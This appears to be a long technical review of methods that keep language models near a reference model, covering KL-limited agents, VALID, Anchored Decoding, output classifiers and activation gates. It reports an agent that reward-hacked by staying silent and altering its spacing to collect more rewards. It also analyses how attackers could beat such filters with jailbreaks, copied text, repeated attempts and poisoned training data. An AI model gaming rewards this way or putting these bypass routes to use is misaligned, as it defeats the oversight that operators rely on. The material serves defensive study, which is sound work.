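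They first tried the usual per-token penalty but couldn't tune it. Either the agent found a rewarding strategy and the penalty became negligible, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. So they built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget for the conversation, set at 10 nats for some agents and 20 for others.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. Empty turns use few tokens, so many of these rewards fit into one conversation, and the agent switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. The first few silences used much of the budget. After that, the reference predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of what remained. With 10 nats, the agent moved towards silence but couldn't sustain it.

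GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the less optimised teacher:

| Comparison | First judged better | First judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Reference against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Reference against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation without raising the total budget, the average divergence per token halved, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. Low divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that an agent behaves like its reference.

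Cohen and colleagues argue that the agents had moved further from real teachers than from the imitator. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. This is plausible but not measured, and the factor is exact only for an agent that always falls silent, which the 10-nat agents didn't always do. They acknowledge that the experiment leaves one part of the theory untested, since silence was simple and rewarding but wasn't simple *because* it was rewarding. The experiment does establish that an optimiser can switch an imitator into a simple, unhelpful pattern with a small, one-time increase in KL divergence.

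### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed alternative replaces "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". It uses an imitator from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Instead of averaging over all its hypotheses about the people, this imitator keeps the most plausible ones and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Here is a case with two plausible hypotheses of equal weight:

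| Teacher's next action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the student | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| Ask a question | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Say nothing | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |

The minimums add up to 0.9, so the imitator asks a person what to do in the remaining tenth of cases. CP-Δ, the copyright method, also takes minimums but rescales them to sum to 1 instead of asking for help.

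If the true description of the people is among the retained hypotheses, the minimum never exceeds the people's own probability for any action. An agent within $k$ bits of this cautious imitator is then also within $k$ bits of the people, and never does anything they would never do. The true description stays in the set with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the plausibility cut-off is low enough relative to $\delta$ and to its prior weight.

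An agent tied to such an imitator must also sometimes stop and ask. The cubes of the imitator's probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time, so requests become rare, but they may never end. For example, a probability of $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$ satisfies this condition and produces about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

The larger problem is that nobody knows how to compute this imitator, even approximately, for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a start, but where a catastrophe is possible, they would not rely on one without a strong argument that it covers every relevant hypothesis. They also accept that staying close to human behavior may keep an agent from reaching the highest levels of ability.

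### Replies and later results

One objection to the theorem is that an agent able to predict its reward in a new situation can probably also predict normal human behaviour there, so a good imitator would have little uncertainty for an optimiser to exploit. But it is often easier to recognise a good outcome than to predict how a person would pursue it. Anyone can recognise a cure for malaria, while few could say which steps a normal researcher would take towards one. An agent is most useful in such cases, which are also where its imitator is least certain.

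Several later studies find that KL penalties are hard to set, though they don't test the theorem directly. *ARMOR* (2026) applied the penalty at the stage of training where over-optimisation appears, using the best model so far as the reference. A very strong penalty kept training stable only by preventing further improvement. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) derives a similar conflict in a simplified setting. Coming within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward requires the penalty's weight to shrink in proportion to $\varepsilon$, but a penalty that weak also permits large harmful changes. It resists them strongly only after the best responses have become exponentially unlikely.

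Some developers periodically replace the reference with the current model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, $n$ rounds of training with these resets have the same result as one round with the penalty coefficient $\beta$ divided by $n$. Ten rounds would raise the limit on how much more likely a response can become from $e^{R/\beta}$ to $e^{10R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the range of the rewards. In experiments, however, resets achieved a much higher true reward than a weaker penalty did at similar reward-model scores, so the result evidently depends on the path training takes as well as on how far the model moves from the original reference.

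Another option is to build the caution into the reward model rather than the reference model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tuned a reward model to avoid overestimating unfamiliar responses. Models trained on it did better without a KL penalty than with one, while those trained on the ordinary reward model still needed the penalty. Without the penalty, the reward model must avoid overestimating any response the optimiser can find.

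### When the reference is narrow by construction

The theorem requires an imitator broad enough to contain a program that switches to planning. A guide like VALID's, with tens of millions of parameters and training text from one domain, almost certainly contains no such program. An agent would therefore have to depart far from the guide to carry out an elaborate plan that depends on knowledge the guide lacks. If the guide spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token of an unfamiliar command would have a probability of $2^{-16.6}$, and a ten-token command would have a probability of $2^{-166}$.

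However, small models readily predict simple patterns such as repetition, as VALID's guide did with the repetitive nonsense in the newsgroup data. An optimiser rewarded for silence or repetition could probably produce it while departing no further from a narrow reference than from Mixtral. This would be a nuisance in a chatbot, but repeating a permitted action could be expensive in an agent that places orders or moves money.

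VALID's guide also does not condition on the prompt, so events in the outside world cannot change its probabilities. This removes the trigger that the proof depends on. But an agent's reference model usually needs information about the situation, because deleting a file may be right in one case and disastrous in another. Giving the imitator that information would make it uncertain about new situations again.

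For agents that choose from a fixed list of actions, developers can set the reference's probability of forbidden actions to exactly zero. Cohen and colleagues observe that no policy with a finite KL divergence from the reference can then take those actions. A language model normally gives every token some probability, so a program would have to set the forbidden ones to zero. The agent could still combine permitted actions in harmful ways, or take harmful actions that the developers failed to forbid.

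A narrow reference also makes it harder to choose a divergence budget. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that staying close to a weak reference caps performance, while loosening the limit lets the agent exploit errors in the reward. An agent can be useful at a small divergence from a reference that imitates competent people, but if the reference models only a domain's vocabulary and style, the developer has to allow many more bits of divergence before the agent can do its job. The optimiser can then use those bits for anything that increases the reward.

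## How much capability each method gives up

When the reference model has little knowledge, a developer must choose between a loose limit and a less useful system. The kind of loss depends on the method. VALID refuses some good answers, Anchored Decoding mixes the reference model's unreliable predictions into good answers, and a divergence limit on an agent restricts how much it can improve on imitation.

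In the table, a "total" guarantee limits the combined probability of a whole set of outputs, such as all harmful ones. A "per string" guarantee limits the probability of each exact wording separately, and an "average" guarantee limits only the KL divergence.

| Method | What the reference must know | Guarantee | Measured loss | Abstention | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-k | Everything except the protected work | Total, for each prompt | 3.5% of images rejected | None, but may redraw endlessly | $1/\nu$ drafts on average |
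| VALID | The domain's wording and style | Per string, for all prompts | PubMedQA: 73.4% to 66.7% at $10^{-5}$, 47.7% at $10^{-10}$ | After $T$ failed tries | Up to $T$ drafts, small guide |
| PRISM, gradient ascent | The domain, plus unwanted examples | Per string, for all prompts | PubMedQA: 72.5% to 65.5% and 45.1% | After $T$ failed tries | Up to $T$ drafts, 1B guide |
| PRISM, classifier | The domain, plus unwanted examples | Per string, no useful total | PubMedQA: 72.5% to 72.4% at both | After $T$ failed tries | Up to $T$ drafts, 1B guide |
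| Anchored Decoding | General English from licensed text | Average, for each reply | Programming: 50.6% to 48.8% at $k=1.5$ | Never | 1.1 times the running time |
| Consensus sampling | The task itself, in several models | Total, for each prompt | 2 of 80 medical answers lost at $s=3$, nearly all at $s=1$ | After $R$ failed tries | Up to $R$ drafts, each scored by $n$ models |
| Contrastive decoding | The fault to avoid | None | School maths up 6.7 points, factual recall down about 2 | Never | About 3% more arithmetic |
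| Small experts (NGSD) | The trait to add or remove | None | School maths: 81.5% to 78.8% | Learned refusals | A small model beside the large one |
| KL-limited agent | How people act | Average, for each episode | Judged worse than the reference in 85–89% of pairs | Never | Reference needed in training |
| Quantilizer | How people act | Total, for each decision | Theory only | Never | At least $1/q$ drafts per decision |

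These losses were measured on different tasks and models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Some of the small losses also come with weak guarantees. For example, Anchored Decoding loses little at $k=1.5$, but its guarantee against copying is almost meaningless at that setting. At $k=0.1$, the guarantee does make copying unlikely, but the replies are barely better than the reference model's. PRISM's classifier loses almost nothing because its scores, unlike probabilities, don't have to sum to 1.

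An operator can count refusals but may not notice when the constraint makes an answer worse. The user at least knows that something is missing when VALID rejects a correct answer. Anchored Decoding still returns a fluent reply when it runs short of budget, and that reply may contain a factual error, such as a wrong birthplace.

### Why the best answers are at risk

Suppose a doctor asks a medical chatbot about a patient's symptoms, and the generator assigns a probability of 1/2 to a reply that correctly names a rare disease. The reference model saw very little about the disease in training and assigns the same reply $2^{-30}$. On a hostile prompt, the generator assigns a probability of 1/2 to a page of tax advice, and the reference again assigns $2^{-30}$. Both replies have a log-likelihood ratio of 29 bits, so if they are equally long, no threshold can accept the diagnosis and reject the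 tax advice.

This problem follows from what the ratio measures. If the generator is well calibrated, so that correct answers occur as often as its probabilities imply, its KL divergence from the reference is the average number of bits by which it predicts those answers better than the reference does. Limiting the divergence therefore limits the generator's advantage, whether that advantage is medical knowledge or a memorised novel.

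In Emde and colleagues' tests on two medical benchmarks, the capability lost depended heavily on the reference model. When VALID was strict enough to cut the ceilings on typical out-of-domain answers by a factor of about $10^{20}$, it still scored about 70 per cent on PubMedQA, whose style the reference model had learned, but only 37 per cent on medical exam questions. Reducing the factor to $10^5$ raised the exam score to 65 per cent, so the stricter filter had been rejecting many correct answers that the generator could produce.

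### The cost of confidence

Even an ordinary answer can fail if the generator is very sure of it. Define a model's average surprise at a reply as minus its log-likelihood divided by the number of tokens $N$. VALID accepts a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ when

$$\underbrace{-\tfrac1N\log_2 G(y)}_{\text{reference's surprise}}\;-\;\underbrace{\left(-\tfrac1N\log_2 p(y\mid x)\right)}_{\text{generator's surprise}}\;\le\;k.$$

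When the generator is nearly certain of its reply, its surprise is close to zero, so the reply passes only if $k$ is at least about as large as the reference's surprise. If the reference gives each token a probability of 0.05, that surprise is $\log_2 20\approx4.3$ bits per token.

Raising $k$ to let confident answers through also raises the upper bound on the probability of forbidden text. The next table continues the earlier ten-token example with one try, where the reference model gives each in-domain token a probability of 0.05 and each out-of-domain token 0.01.

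| Generator's probability per token for the good answer | Smallest $k$ that accepts it | Ceiling on a forbidden 10-token reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 bits | $1.0\times10^{-17}$ |
| 0.2 | 2.0 bits | $1.0\times10^{-14}$ |
| 0.5 | 3.3 bits | $1.0\times10^{-10}$ |
| 0.9 | 4.2 bits | $3.6\times10^{-8}$ |
| 1 | 4.3 bits | $1.0\times10^{-7}$ |

The ceiling rises by a factor of ten billion from the first row to the last, although the good answer and the reference stay the same. The limit on a whole forbidden subject weakens more. It becomes useless when a writer has 25 usable choices for each token at $k=2$, but only five at $k=4.3$.

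The last row shows that even a better generator never needs a $k$ above 4.3 to give this particular answer, because its probability cannot exceed 1. But a better generator also gives answers that the weaker one would not have found. The reference can assign those arbitrarily low probabilities, so they may need a larger $k$.

Confidence also makes extra tries nearly useless, because the drafts hardly differ. The remaining option is to raise $k$, which is a worse tradeoff for long answers. Raising it by only 0.1 adds 10 bits to the logarithm of the ceiling on a 100-token reply, about four times as much as going from one try to five adds.

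The proof holds only if the check uses the probability with which the program actually draws the reply, which depends on the sampling settings. A program that always takes the most likely token produces its reply with probability 1, even if the model gave each token a probability of only 0.4. If the check uses the 0.4, it will accept replies that break the bound. Raising the temperature spreads the generator's probability over more replies, so more wordings pass the check, but it also makes mistakes more likely.

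When the generator gives every token it writes a probability near 1, its probabilities no longer help to separate unusual subjects from unusual wording. The test then amounts to refusing any text with a low likelihood per token under the reference model, which is close to the rule that ranked house numbers above familiar photographs.

Anchored Decoding has the same problem at single tokens. Choosing a word with near certainty when the reference model gives it a probability of 0.05 uses about 3 nats, or two tokens' allowance at $k=1.5$. The program can usually fit in a few such words by using allowance left over from predictable ones, but this is harder in a reply full of names, doses and dates.

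### Models that reason before answering

Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before the answer. Let $r$ be the reasoning and $y$ the answer that the user sees. The answer's overall probability is an average over everything the model might have thought first:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_r p(r\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,r).$$

Nobody can compute this sum. Software can easily compute $p(y\mid x,r)$, the answer's probability given the reasoning the model wrote, because the model produces a probability for each token as it generates the answer. Suppose VALID's check uses this probability and accepts the answer only if $p(y\mid x,r)\le2^{kN}G(y)$, where $N$ counts only the answer's tokens.

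The bound survives. For any one chain of reasoning, the probability that the model writes $y$ next and the program accepts it is at most $2^{kN}G(y)$. This limit is the same for every chain, so averaging over the chains cannot exceed it. With $T$ tries,

$$M(y\mid x)\;\le\;T\sum_r p(r\mid x)\,2^{kN}G(y)\;=\;T\cdot2^{kN}\cdot G(y).$$

The proof assumes nothing about the content of the reasoning $r$, so it holds even if $r$ is misleading, unreadable, or includes documents and tool results that an attacker wrote. However, it covers only the final answer. Any reasoning the user can read, and any emails the model sends during reasoning, need their own checks.

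Rejections should become more common, because the reasoning usually settles what the answer will say. Suppose a model would give one of sixteen ten-token answers equally often. Each has an overall probability of 1/16. Once the reasoning has settled on one, its probability is close to 1, so its log-likelihood ratio rises by 4 bits, or 0.4 bits per token. In general, the average rise is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x,r)}{p(y\mid x)}\right]=I(y;r\mid x)\ge0,$$

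where $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that the reasoning reveals about the answer. The more the reasoning determines the answer, the stricter the check becomes.

A program could estimate the answer's overall probability by generating several chains of reasoning and averaging its probability across them. That would avoid some unnecessary rejections, but it would replace the exact bound with a statistical estimate, and each extra chain takes as much compute as the original.

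Retries also use many tokens. If the program keeps the reasoning and redraws only the answer, it will probably get nearly the same answer, so it has to redo the reasoning each time. With 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 100-token answer, five tries use 25,500 tokens.

The alternative is to run the reasoning through the reference model as well. A reference model trained on finished medical answers has had no examples of reasoning to learn from, so its developers would need to collect approved reasoning. Emde and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested a generator that answers directly, so a reasoning model with the same reference model would probably have a higher refusal rate than they reported.

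### Other ways to keep a model within a domain

The simplest alternative is to deploy the narrow reference model alone. The risk is then that of the reference model, without the extra allowance of $k$ bits. But the narrow model is much less capable, as the toy sorting task and TinyComma's biographies showed. It is still a sensible choice when it does the job well enough, as it may for classifying requests into a few categories.

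**Output classifiers.** *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) checks a reply while the generator is writing it. After each sentence or similar unit, a guardrail model (a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text) scores the reply so far. If the risk is too high, the program deletes the last unit and has the generator write it again. If the generator gets stuck, the program adds random noise to its stored internal state to produce something different.

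The guarantee comes from a calibration set, a sample of prompts on which the developers measure the average risk. Standard statistical inequalities then give an upper limit for future prompts. With 500 prompts and a measured average of 5 per cent, for example, the true average is below 8 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. (The printed theorem refers to the risk of a single output, but the method of proof and the experiments concern the average.)

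"Risk" here means the guardrail's estimate that a reply is unsafe, so it excludes harm that the guardrail misses. The limit covers every wording but holds only if future prompts resemble the calibration prompts. The same is true of the bound that Jawad and colleagues calculate for filters. Kang and colleagues included optimised jailbreaks in their tests, and measured risk stayed below the chosen limit of 10 per cent.

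The developers also state that deleting and rewriting units, without the added noise, samples exactly from the generator's distribution over approved replies, which is not true in general. Suppose two harmless openings are equally likely, but only 1 per cent of continuations from the first are acceptable, while all continuations from the second are. If the program restarted from scratch after each failure, about 1 per cent of its finished replies would use the first opening. Because it deletes only the last unit, half of them do. Token-by-token CP-Δ has the same flaw. The flaw doesn't undermine the program's risk limit, because the developers measure risk on its actual outputs.

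The method took about 7 seconds per reply, or under 5 when the guardrail reused earlier computations. Choosing the safest of ten complete replies took over 40 seconds and produced riskier replies on average.

**Internal activations.** Activations are the numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a simple linear classifier on the activations at one layer to recognise requests outside a service's scope. The system can then refuse these requests before generating a draft, which saves computation.

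Unlike VALID's guarantee, its guarantee limits how often the gate refuses valid requests. The developers choose $\varepsilon$ and set the threshold using $M$ valid requests, which limits the share of future valid requests that the gate refuses to $\varepsilon + 1/(M+1)$. With 999 valid requests and an $\varepsilon$ of 5 per cent, the limit is 5.1 per cent. The guarantee does not limit the share of unwanted requests that get through.

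A second test is applied to the stream of requests. Suppose the gate normally refuses at most 5 per cent of requests and the operator wants to detect a refusal rate of 50 per cent. Each refusal then multiplies the evidence of a change by 10, and each acceptance multiplies it by 0.53. Two refusals in a row give 100, which is past the usual threshold of 20. The operator can then infer that the traffic as a whole has changed, but can't identify the bad requests from this test.

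One difficult task, tested with Llama 2 7B, was to separate some kinds of banking request from others. To catch 95 per cent of out-of-scope requests, the method had to refuse 18 per cent of valid ones, while standard detectors had to refuse at least 83 per cent. Part of this advantage probably comes from training on out-of-scope examples, which the standard detectors don't use. The six test conditions included paraphrases but no jailbreaks.

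*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) describes a method that needs only in-domain examples. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that translate a layer's activations into a small number of active features, many of which match recognisable concepts. It takes the ten strongest features at each layer and learns which combinations of features usually occur from one layer to the next. A request that produces unfamiliar combinations gets a high anomaly score.

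In a preliminary version, using pairs of neighbouring layers instead of single layers raised the average AUROC from 0.84 to 0.92. The finished method offers no guarantee, but on several datasets it was competitive with the likelihood ratio between a general model and its fine-tuned copy. With the smaller of two generators, it did badly on a dataset of 150 narrowly defined requests because many of the requests activated the same broad features.

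Both gates read the question, so unlike VALID's guide, they could catch a user who asks a tax chatbot how often to shower. But an attacker could word the question to get past them. A company could put a gate in front of VALID and keep VALID's certificate, since refusing more requests can't make any string more likely. If the gate refuses 5 per cent of valid requests and VALID refuses 10 per cent, together they would refuse at most 15 per cent.

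**Changing the model.** Delcourt, Baek and colleagues compared several ways to restrict small Llama 3.2 models to science and mathematics. Instructions in the prompt often made the models worse without keeping them on topic. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on other subjects only modestly. Classifiers on the models' internal activations worked best, with over 90 per cent accuracy at the best layers and little effect on performance in the permitted subjects. The models were weak to begin with, answering only 33 and 48 per cent of the science questions correctly, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much capability a strong model would lose.

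They also summarise an earlier study by Yunis and colleagues, which got better resistance to attack by combining fine-tuning with "circuit breakers", a training method that redirects the model's internal representation of unwanted content so that the model can't continue normally. In that study, classifiers on activations also rejected unwanted requests well, but refused more good ones.

Unlearning is a poor fit for this problem because a medical chatbot would have to forget everything except medicine and the general knowledge that medicine depends on. Developers can't list all of that in advance. Companies that rent a shared model usually can't change its weights either.

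### What a developer needs

The methods require different amounts of access to the generator. CP-k and VALID need only the probability the generator gave to the reply it wrote, plus a reference model that the developer runs. Consensus sampling needs more, because each model must score replies that other models wrote. *Anchored Decoding*, contrastive decoding and steering need the probabilities of all plausible next tokens and control over which one is chosen. In practice, a developer using one of these last three methods must run the generator or persuade its provider to run the method.

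Commercial interfaces often withhold token probabilities. During 2025, Anthropic's returned none, while OpenAI's returned them for ordinary chat models but not for its reasoning models. Providers change these terms, so a developer should check the current documentation before choosing a method. The developer should also check whether the reported probabilities already reflect the temperature. A provider can always run the reference-model check on its own servers, but the customer must then trust the result.

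The alternatives have access problems too. Gates like SCOPE need the model's activations. Kang and colleagues reasonably present their certification as suitable for closed models, since it needs only prompts and outputs. But their rewriting algorithm reads token probabilities and alters the generator's internal state.

Token-by-token methods also need models with matching vocabularies, or a conversion such as Anchored Decoding's byte-level version. Methods that score complete replies can instead re-split the text into the reference model's tokens. The same text can often be split into tokens in several ways, and the generator might produce any of them, so the exact bound for the text is the sum of the bounds for all the splits.

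The reference model needs training data that matches the desired answers in both style and subject. PRISM needs less approved text than VALID, but it also needs examples of unwanted answers. A company with little approved text can have the generator write more, but someone should check that text, because the reference model will treat any mistakes in it as normal.

The main experiments used open models, such as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, that are far behind the leading models of late 2026. A stronger generator would probably be more certain of its answers and know more things that the reference doesn't, and both would increase refusals at a given $k$.

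Those experiments also concern single replies. An agent takes many steps, and each one adds a chance of a wrongful rejection. If a filter wrongly rejects 5 per cent of good actions, and each rejection ends the task, an agent has only an 8 per cent chance of completing 50 steps. For the agent to finish 95 per cent of such tasks, the filter could wrongly reject only about one good action in a thousand.

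## The reference model as a target

If a reference model checks the output, an attacker who jailbreaks the generator must still get it to produce text that is likely enough under the reference. The attacker can search for text that already is, use the prompt to shift the reference's probabilities, or tamper with the reference's training data. How well the first two work depends largely on whether the reference receives the prompt.

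### References with and without the prompt

The safe models of Vyas and colleagues and the reference model in *Anchored Decoding* receive the same prompt as the generator, whereas VALID's guide receives only the reply. This difference matters most when the prompt already contains the unwanted text.

Suppose a user pastes 100 tokens into a medical chatbot and asks for an exact copy. The generator repeats each token with probability 0.999, and a reference that receives the prompt repeats it with probability 0.99. A guide that receives only the reply assigns a probability of 0.05 to each medical token and 0.01 to every other token, as in the earlier examples. The table shows the log-likelihood ratio of the whole copy.

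| Pasted text | Reference with the prompt | Guide without the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A letter about a patient | 1.3 bits | 432 bits |
| Tax advice | 1.3 bits | 664 bits |

If the reference model sees the prompt, the copied tax advice and the copied patient's letter have the same small ratio, so both pass at almost any threshold. Vyas and colleagues accept this for copyright, but a company that fears embarrassing screenshots could not. If the reference model doesn't see the prompt, the ratios differ by 232 bits, and pasting the tax advice into the prompt doesn't help the attacker. However, at $k=2$ the limit for 100 tokens is 200 bits, so VALID also rejects the patient's letter. A doctor who wants the chatbot to correct a letter's spelling needs a threshold above 4.3 bits per token, which loosens the limit on all other text.

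The prefix debt in Anchored Decoding keeps the start of a reply close to the reference model. This helps when the prompt is the opening of a novel that the reference doesn't know. It would probably do little when the prompt contains the whole passage and a request to repeat it, because the reference can also copy from the prompt.

A jailbreak may also work on a reference that receives the prompt, but it can only bring out what that model has learned. This limit is strong for a novel the reference never saw, but weaker for harmful advice, because a large collection of openly licensed text probably contains some. A prompt that makes such advice more likely under both models can leave the ratio of their probabilities small.

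A compromise would be to give the guide a little context that the user can influence only slightly. For example, the operator could define 16 subject labels and have a program choose one for each prompt. Even if an attacker controls the choice, no reply's likelihood can exceed 16 times its average over the labels, so the attacker gains at most 4 bits. The guide could then use the label "kidney disease" to predict the answer's vocabulary, but it still couldn't predict a patient's name.

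### The attacker's problem under VALID

Against an unprotected generator, an attacker who wants a particular reply $y$ looks for the prompt that makes it most likely. Emde and colleagues show that VALID changes this problem. With one try, the attacker must solve

$$\max_x\;p(y\mid x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad p(y\mid x)\le 2^{kN}G(y).$$

The best possible attack therefore raises the generator's probability only to the ceiling. In the ten-token example with $k=2$, the ceiling on the out-of-domain reply was about $10^{-14}$. The table also shows a version with a gradual cutoff, like that of Smooth-CP-k, which Emde and colleagues suggest for future work because it has the same bound.

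| Generator's probability for the reply | Probability with VALID | With a gradual cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-16}$ | $10^{-16}$ | $10^{-16}$ |
| $10^{-14}$ | $10^{-14}$ | $10^{-14}$ |
| $10^{-10}$ | 0 | $10^{-14}$ |
| 0.35 | 0 | $10^{-14}$ |

An ordinary jailbreak makes the reply as likely as possible, so it falls in the last row and fails against VALID. With a gradual cutoff, the same jailbreak would reach the ceiling, so the attacker would no longer have to avoid making the reply too likely. Both rules have the same certificate, but the sharp cutoff is harder to attack.

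Emde and colleagues give further reasons to expect an attack to be difficult. The constraint applies to the whole reply and can't be split into constraints on individual tokens, so attacks that optimise a prompt token by token are poorly suited to it. The attacker also has to estimate the guide's likelihood without having the guide. These reasons come from the form of the problem and are weak evidence of how a determined attacker would fare in practice. The ceiling doesn't depend on them, and even an attacker who solved the problem perfectly would get this reply about once in $10^{14}$ requests.

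Allowing more tries increases the most an attacker can gain, but makes that maximum harder to reach. The program stops at the first draft that passes, so the attacker needs almost all the generator's other drafts to fail.

This analysis concerns one exact string. An attacker who would accept any wording faces only the much weaker limit on the whole subject.

### Replies that the guide wrongly rates as likely

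The ceiling is low only when the guide gives the text a low likelihood, and a small guide can give a high likelihood to clearly out-of-domain text, as it did with the repetitive nonsense in the newsgroup data. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might ask the generator to copy such text from the prompt into its reply, along with the harmful content.

Copied text can help the attacker in the same way as a long medical preamble, by using less than its share of the allowance. At $k=2$, a token that the generator copies with near certainty uses less than its share only if the guide gives it a probability above 1/4, so the attack works only with text that the guide predicts well.

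Emde and colleagues argue that an attacker learns only whether a reply passed, and has no access to the guide's weights or likelihoods. This secrecy is useful but fragile, because their medical guide learned mostly from a public dataset, and anyone who trains a similar model on the same data will get roughly similar likelihoods. Every accepted or rejected reply also reveals something about the threshold. An operator can slow an attacker's progress by showing the same message for abstentions and ordinary refusals, and by limiting accounts that cause many abstentions.

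Another argument is that the guide was never trained on instructions for building a bomb, so it is extremely unlikely to produce coherent, correct and harmful content. This is convincing for text the guide writes itself, but in this system the generator writes the reply and the guide only scores it. The gap in the guide's training protects the system if the guide gives the harmful part a low enough probability to outweigh the rest of the reply. That is plausible for a list of unusual chemicals, but much less so for a wrong dose of a common medicine, which uses the same words as good advice.

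A developer could reduce the problem by applying the test to every stretch of, say, 20 tokens as well as to the whole reply. Text at one end of the reply could then no longer compensate for text at the other. The proof of the ceiling would still hold, because the program would accept only replies that also pass the original test. However, the program would wrongly reject more replies, because an average over 20 tokens varies more than an average over 200.

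### Repeated attempts

An attacker can send the same prompt many times. If each reply is harmful with probability $p$, the chance of at least one harmful reply in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For small $p$, this is close to $np$ until $np$ approaches 1. The last column in the table is a year of traffic at 10 requests per second.

| Chance per reply | 1,000 replies | 1 million replies | 315 million replies |
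|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 27% |

Emde and colleagues recommend a ceiling of $10^{-9}$ for such a system. A string with that ceiling would therefore have at most a 27 per cent chance of appearing within a year, and at most a 79 per cent chance within five years. The chances would be this high only if every request were the best possible attack.

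The formula assumes independent replies, but it still gives an upper limit on the chance of harm when the attacker adapts. If $p$ limits the risk for every prompt, it limits the risk of the next reply whatever the attacker has learned so far, so the chance of getting through $n$ attempts without harm is at least $(1-p)^n$.

It also shows where a limit on the number of requests would help. In the earlier example of consensus sampling, the models gave harmful advice once in a million replies, so with 16 tries per request, the chance of harmful advice was at most 16 in a million. An attacker would need at least 43,000 requests for an even chance of success. To keep one account's chance below 1 per cent, the operator could allow it about 600 requests on risky subjects. An attacker could get round this by using many accounts, though at some expense.

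None of this protects against an attacker who combines individually harmless replies into something harmful. In the worst case Cohen describes, each reply leaks up to $k$ bits of the training data. A page of 3,000 characters, stored at 8 bits each, is 24,000 bits. With $k = 20$, an attacker could recover the page in 1,200 replies. Limiting the combined leak would require tracking each user across conversations.

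### Tampering with the training data

Someone who can alter the reference model's training data can attack the system without a clever prompt. For a forbidden reply of 30 tokens, with $k=2$ and one try, the ceiling on the reply's probability reaches 1 once the reference model gives it a probability of $2^{-60}$, or about $10^{-18}$. That takes an average probability of only one in four per token, which is far short of reciting the text. If the reference model had 200,000 training examples and reproduced one of them as often as it occurred in the data, that example's probability would be $5\times10^{-6}$, far above that threshold. So a few planted copies of a text, or even one, might remove the protection against it.

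The certificate would still be correct because it uses the trained guide's likelihoods, which include the effect of any planted text. The developers would see a ceiling of 1 if they checked the planted string. The danger comes from strings they don't think to check.

Even honest developers may train a guide on text they should have left out. VALID's medical guide was trained partly on the generator's answers, so it could pick up a hidden fault from them. PRISM's developers control only the last part of their guide's training.

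In copyright protection, the equivalent problem is provenance, meaning where each text came from and who had the right to license it. *Anchored Decoding* warns that the practical meaning of its guarantee depends on the reference being "genuinely copyright-free". Someone may have uploaded a protected novel under an open licence that they had no right to grant. If the reference memorised it, the two models would assign similar probabilities to its wording, and the generator could reproduce it while using almost none of its budget. TinyComma, the paper's smaller reference model, is public, so outsiders can test it for such mistakes. Attackers can also compute its likelihoods exactly, so the defence can't depend on keeping the model secret, as it does with VALID's guide.

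Vyas and colleagues suggest training a safe model only on data from before the protected work existed. Such data cannot contain the work, and an attacker cannot plant text in a copy that the developers have already saved. This method requires reliable dates and does not protect older works.

#### Certifying a model against planted data

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) calculate how many training examples an attacker would have to change to alter a model's output. They cite earlier research that found that corrupting as little as 0.01 per cent of the training data can plant hidden behaviour.

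They divide the data into separate parts, train one model on each, and let the models vote on the next token. Changing one example affects only one model, though in the worst case it can change that model's vote to anything. Suppose 50 models vote as follows:

| Next token | Votes |
|---|---|
| "Take" | 26 |
| "Use" | 18 |
| A harmful token | 6 |

An attacker must alter at least four models to change the winner at all, since altering four could turn 26 against 18 into a tie. The attacker must alter at least 11 to make the harmful token win, because that token has to overtake both of the others. Ghitu and Wicker call resistance to any change *stability* and resistance to a chosen harmful output *validity*. Earlier methods certified only stability, which is often needlessly strict for language because a different first word may be harmless.

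Each token depends on the ones before it, so for a valid result, Ghitu and Wicker test each token of the harmful text as if the attacker had already produced all the earlier ones. The attack succeeds only if the attacker produces every token, so the hardest token limits it.

The method certified that an agent's tool calls (commands to other software) would stay valid if up to 0.5 per cent of the dataset were changed. For models trained on human preferences, it certified stability over 8 tokens. In tests with planted backdoors, voting cut the attacks' success rate from 40–48 per cent to below 6 per cent. The main drawback is that every model has to run for each token. Fine-tuning only part of each model reduces the delay but weakens the guarantee.

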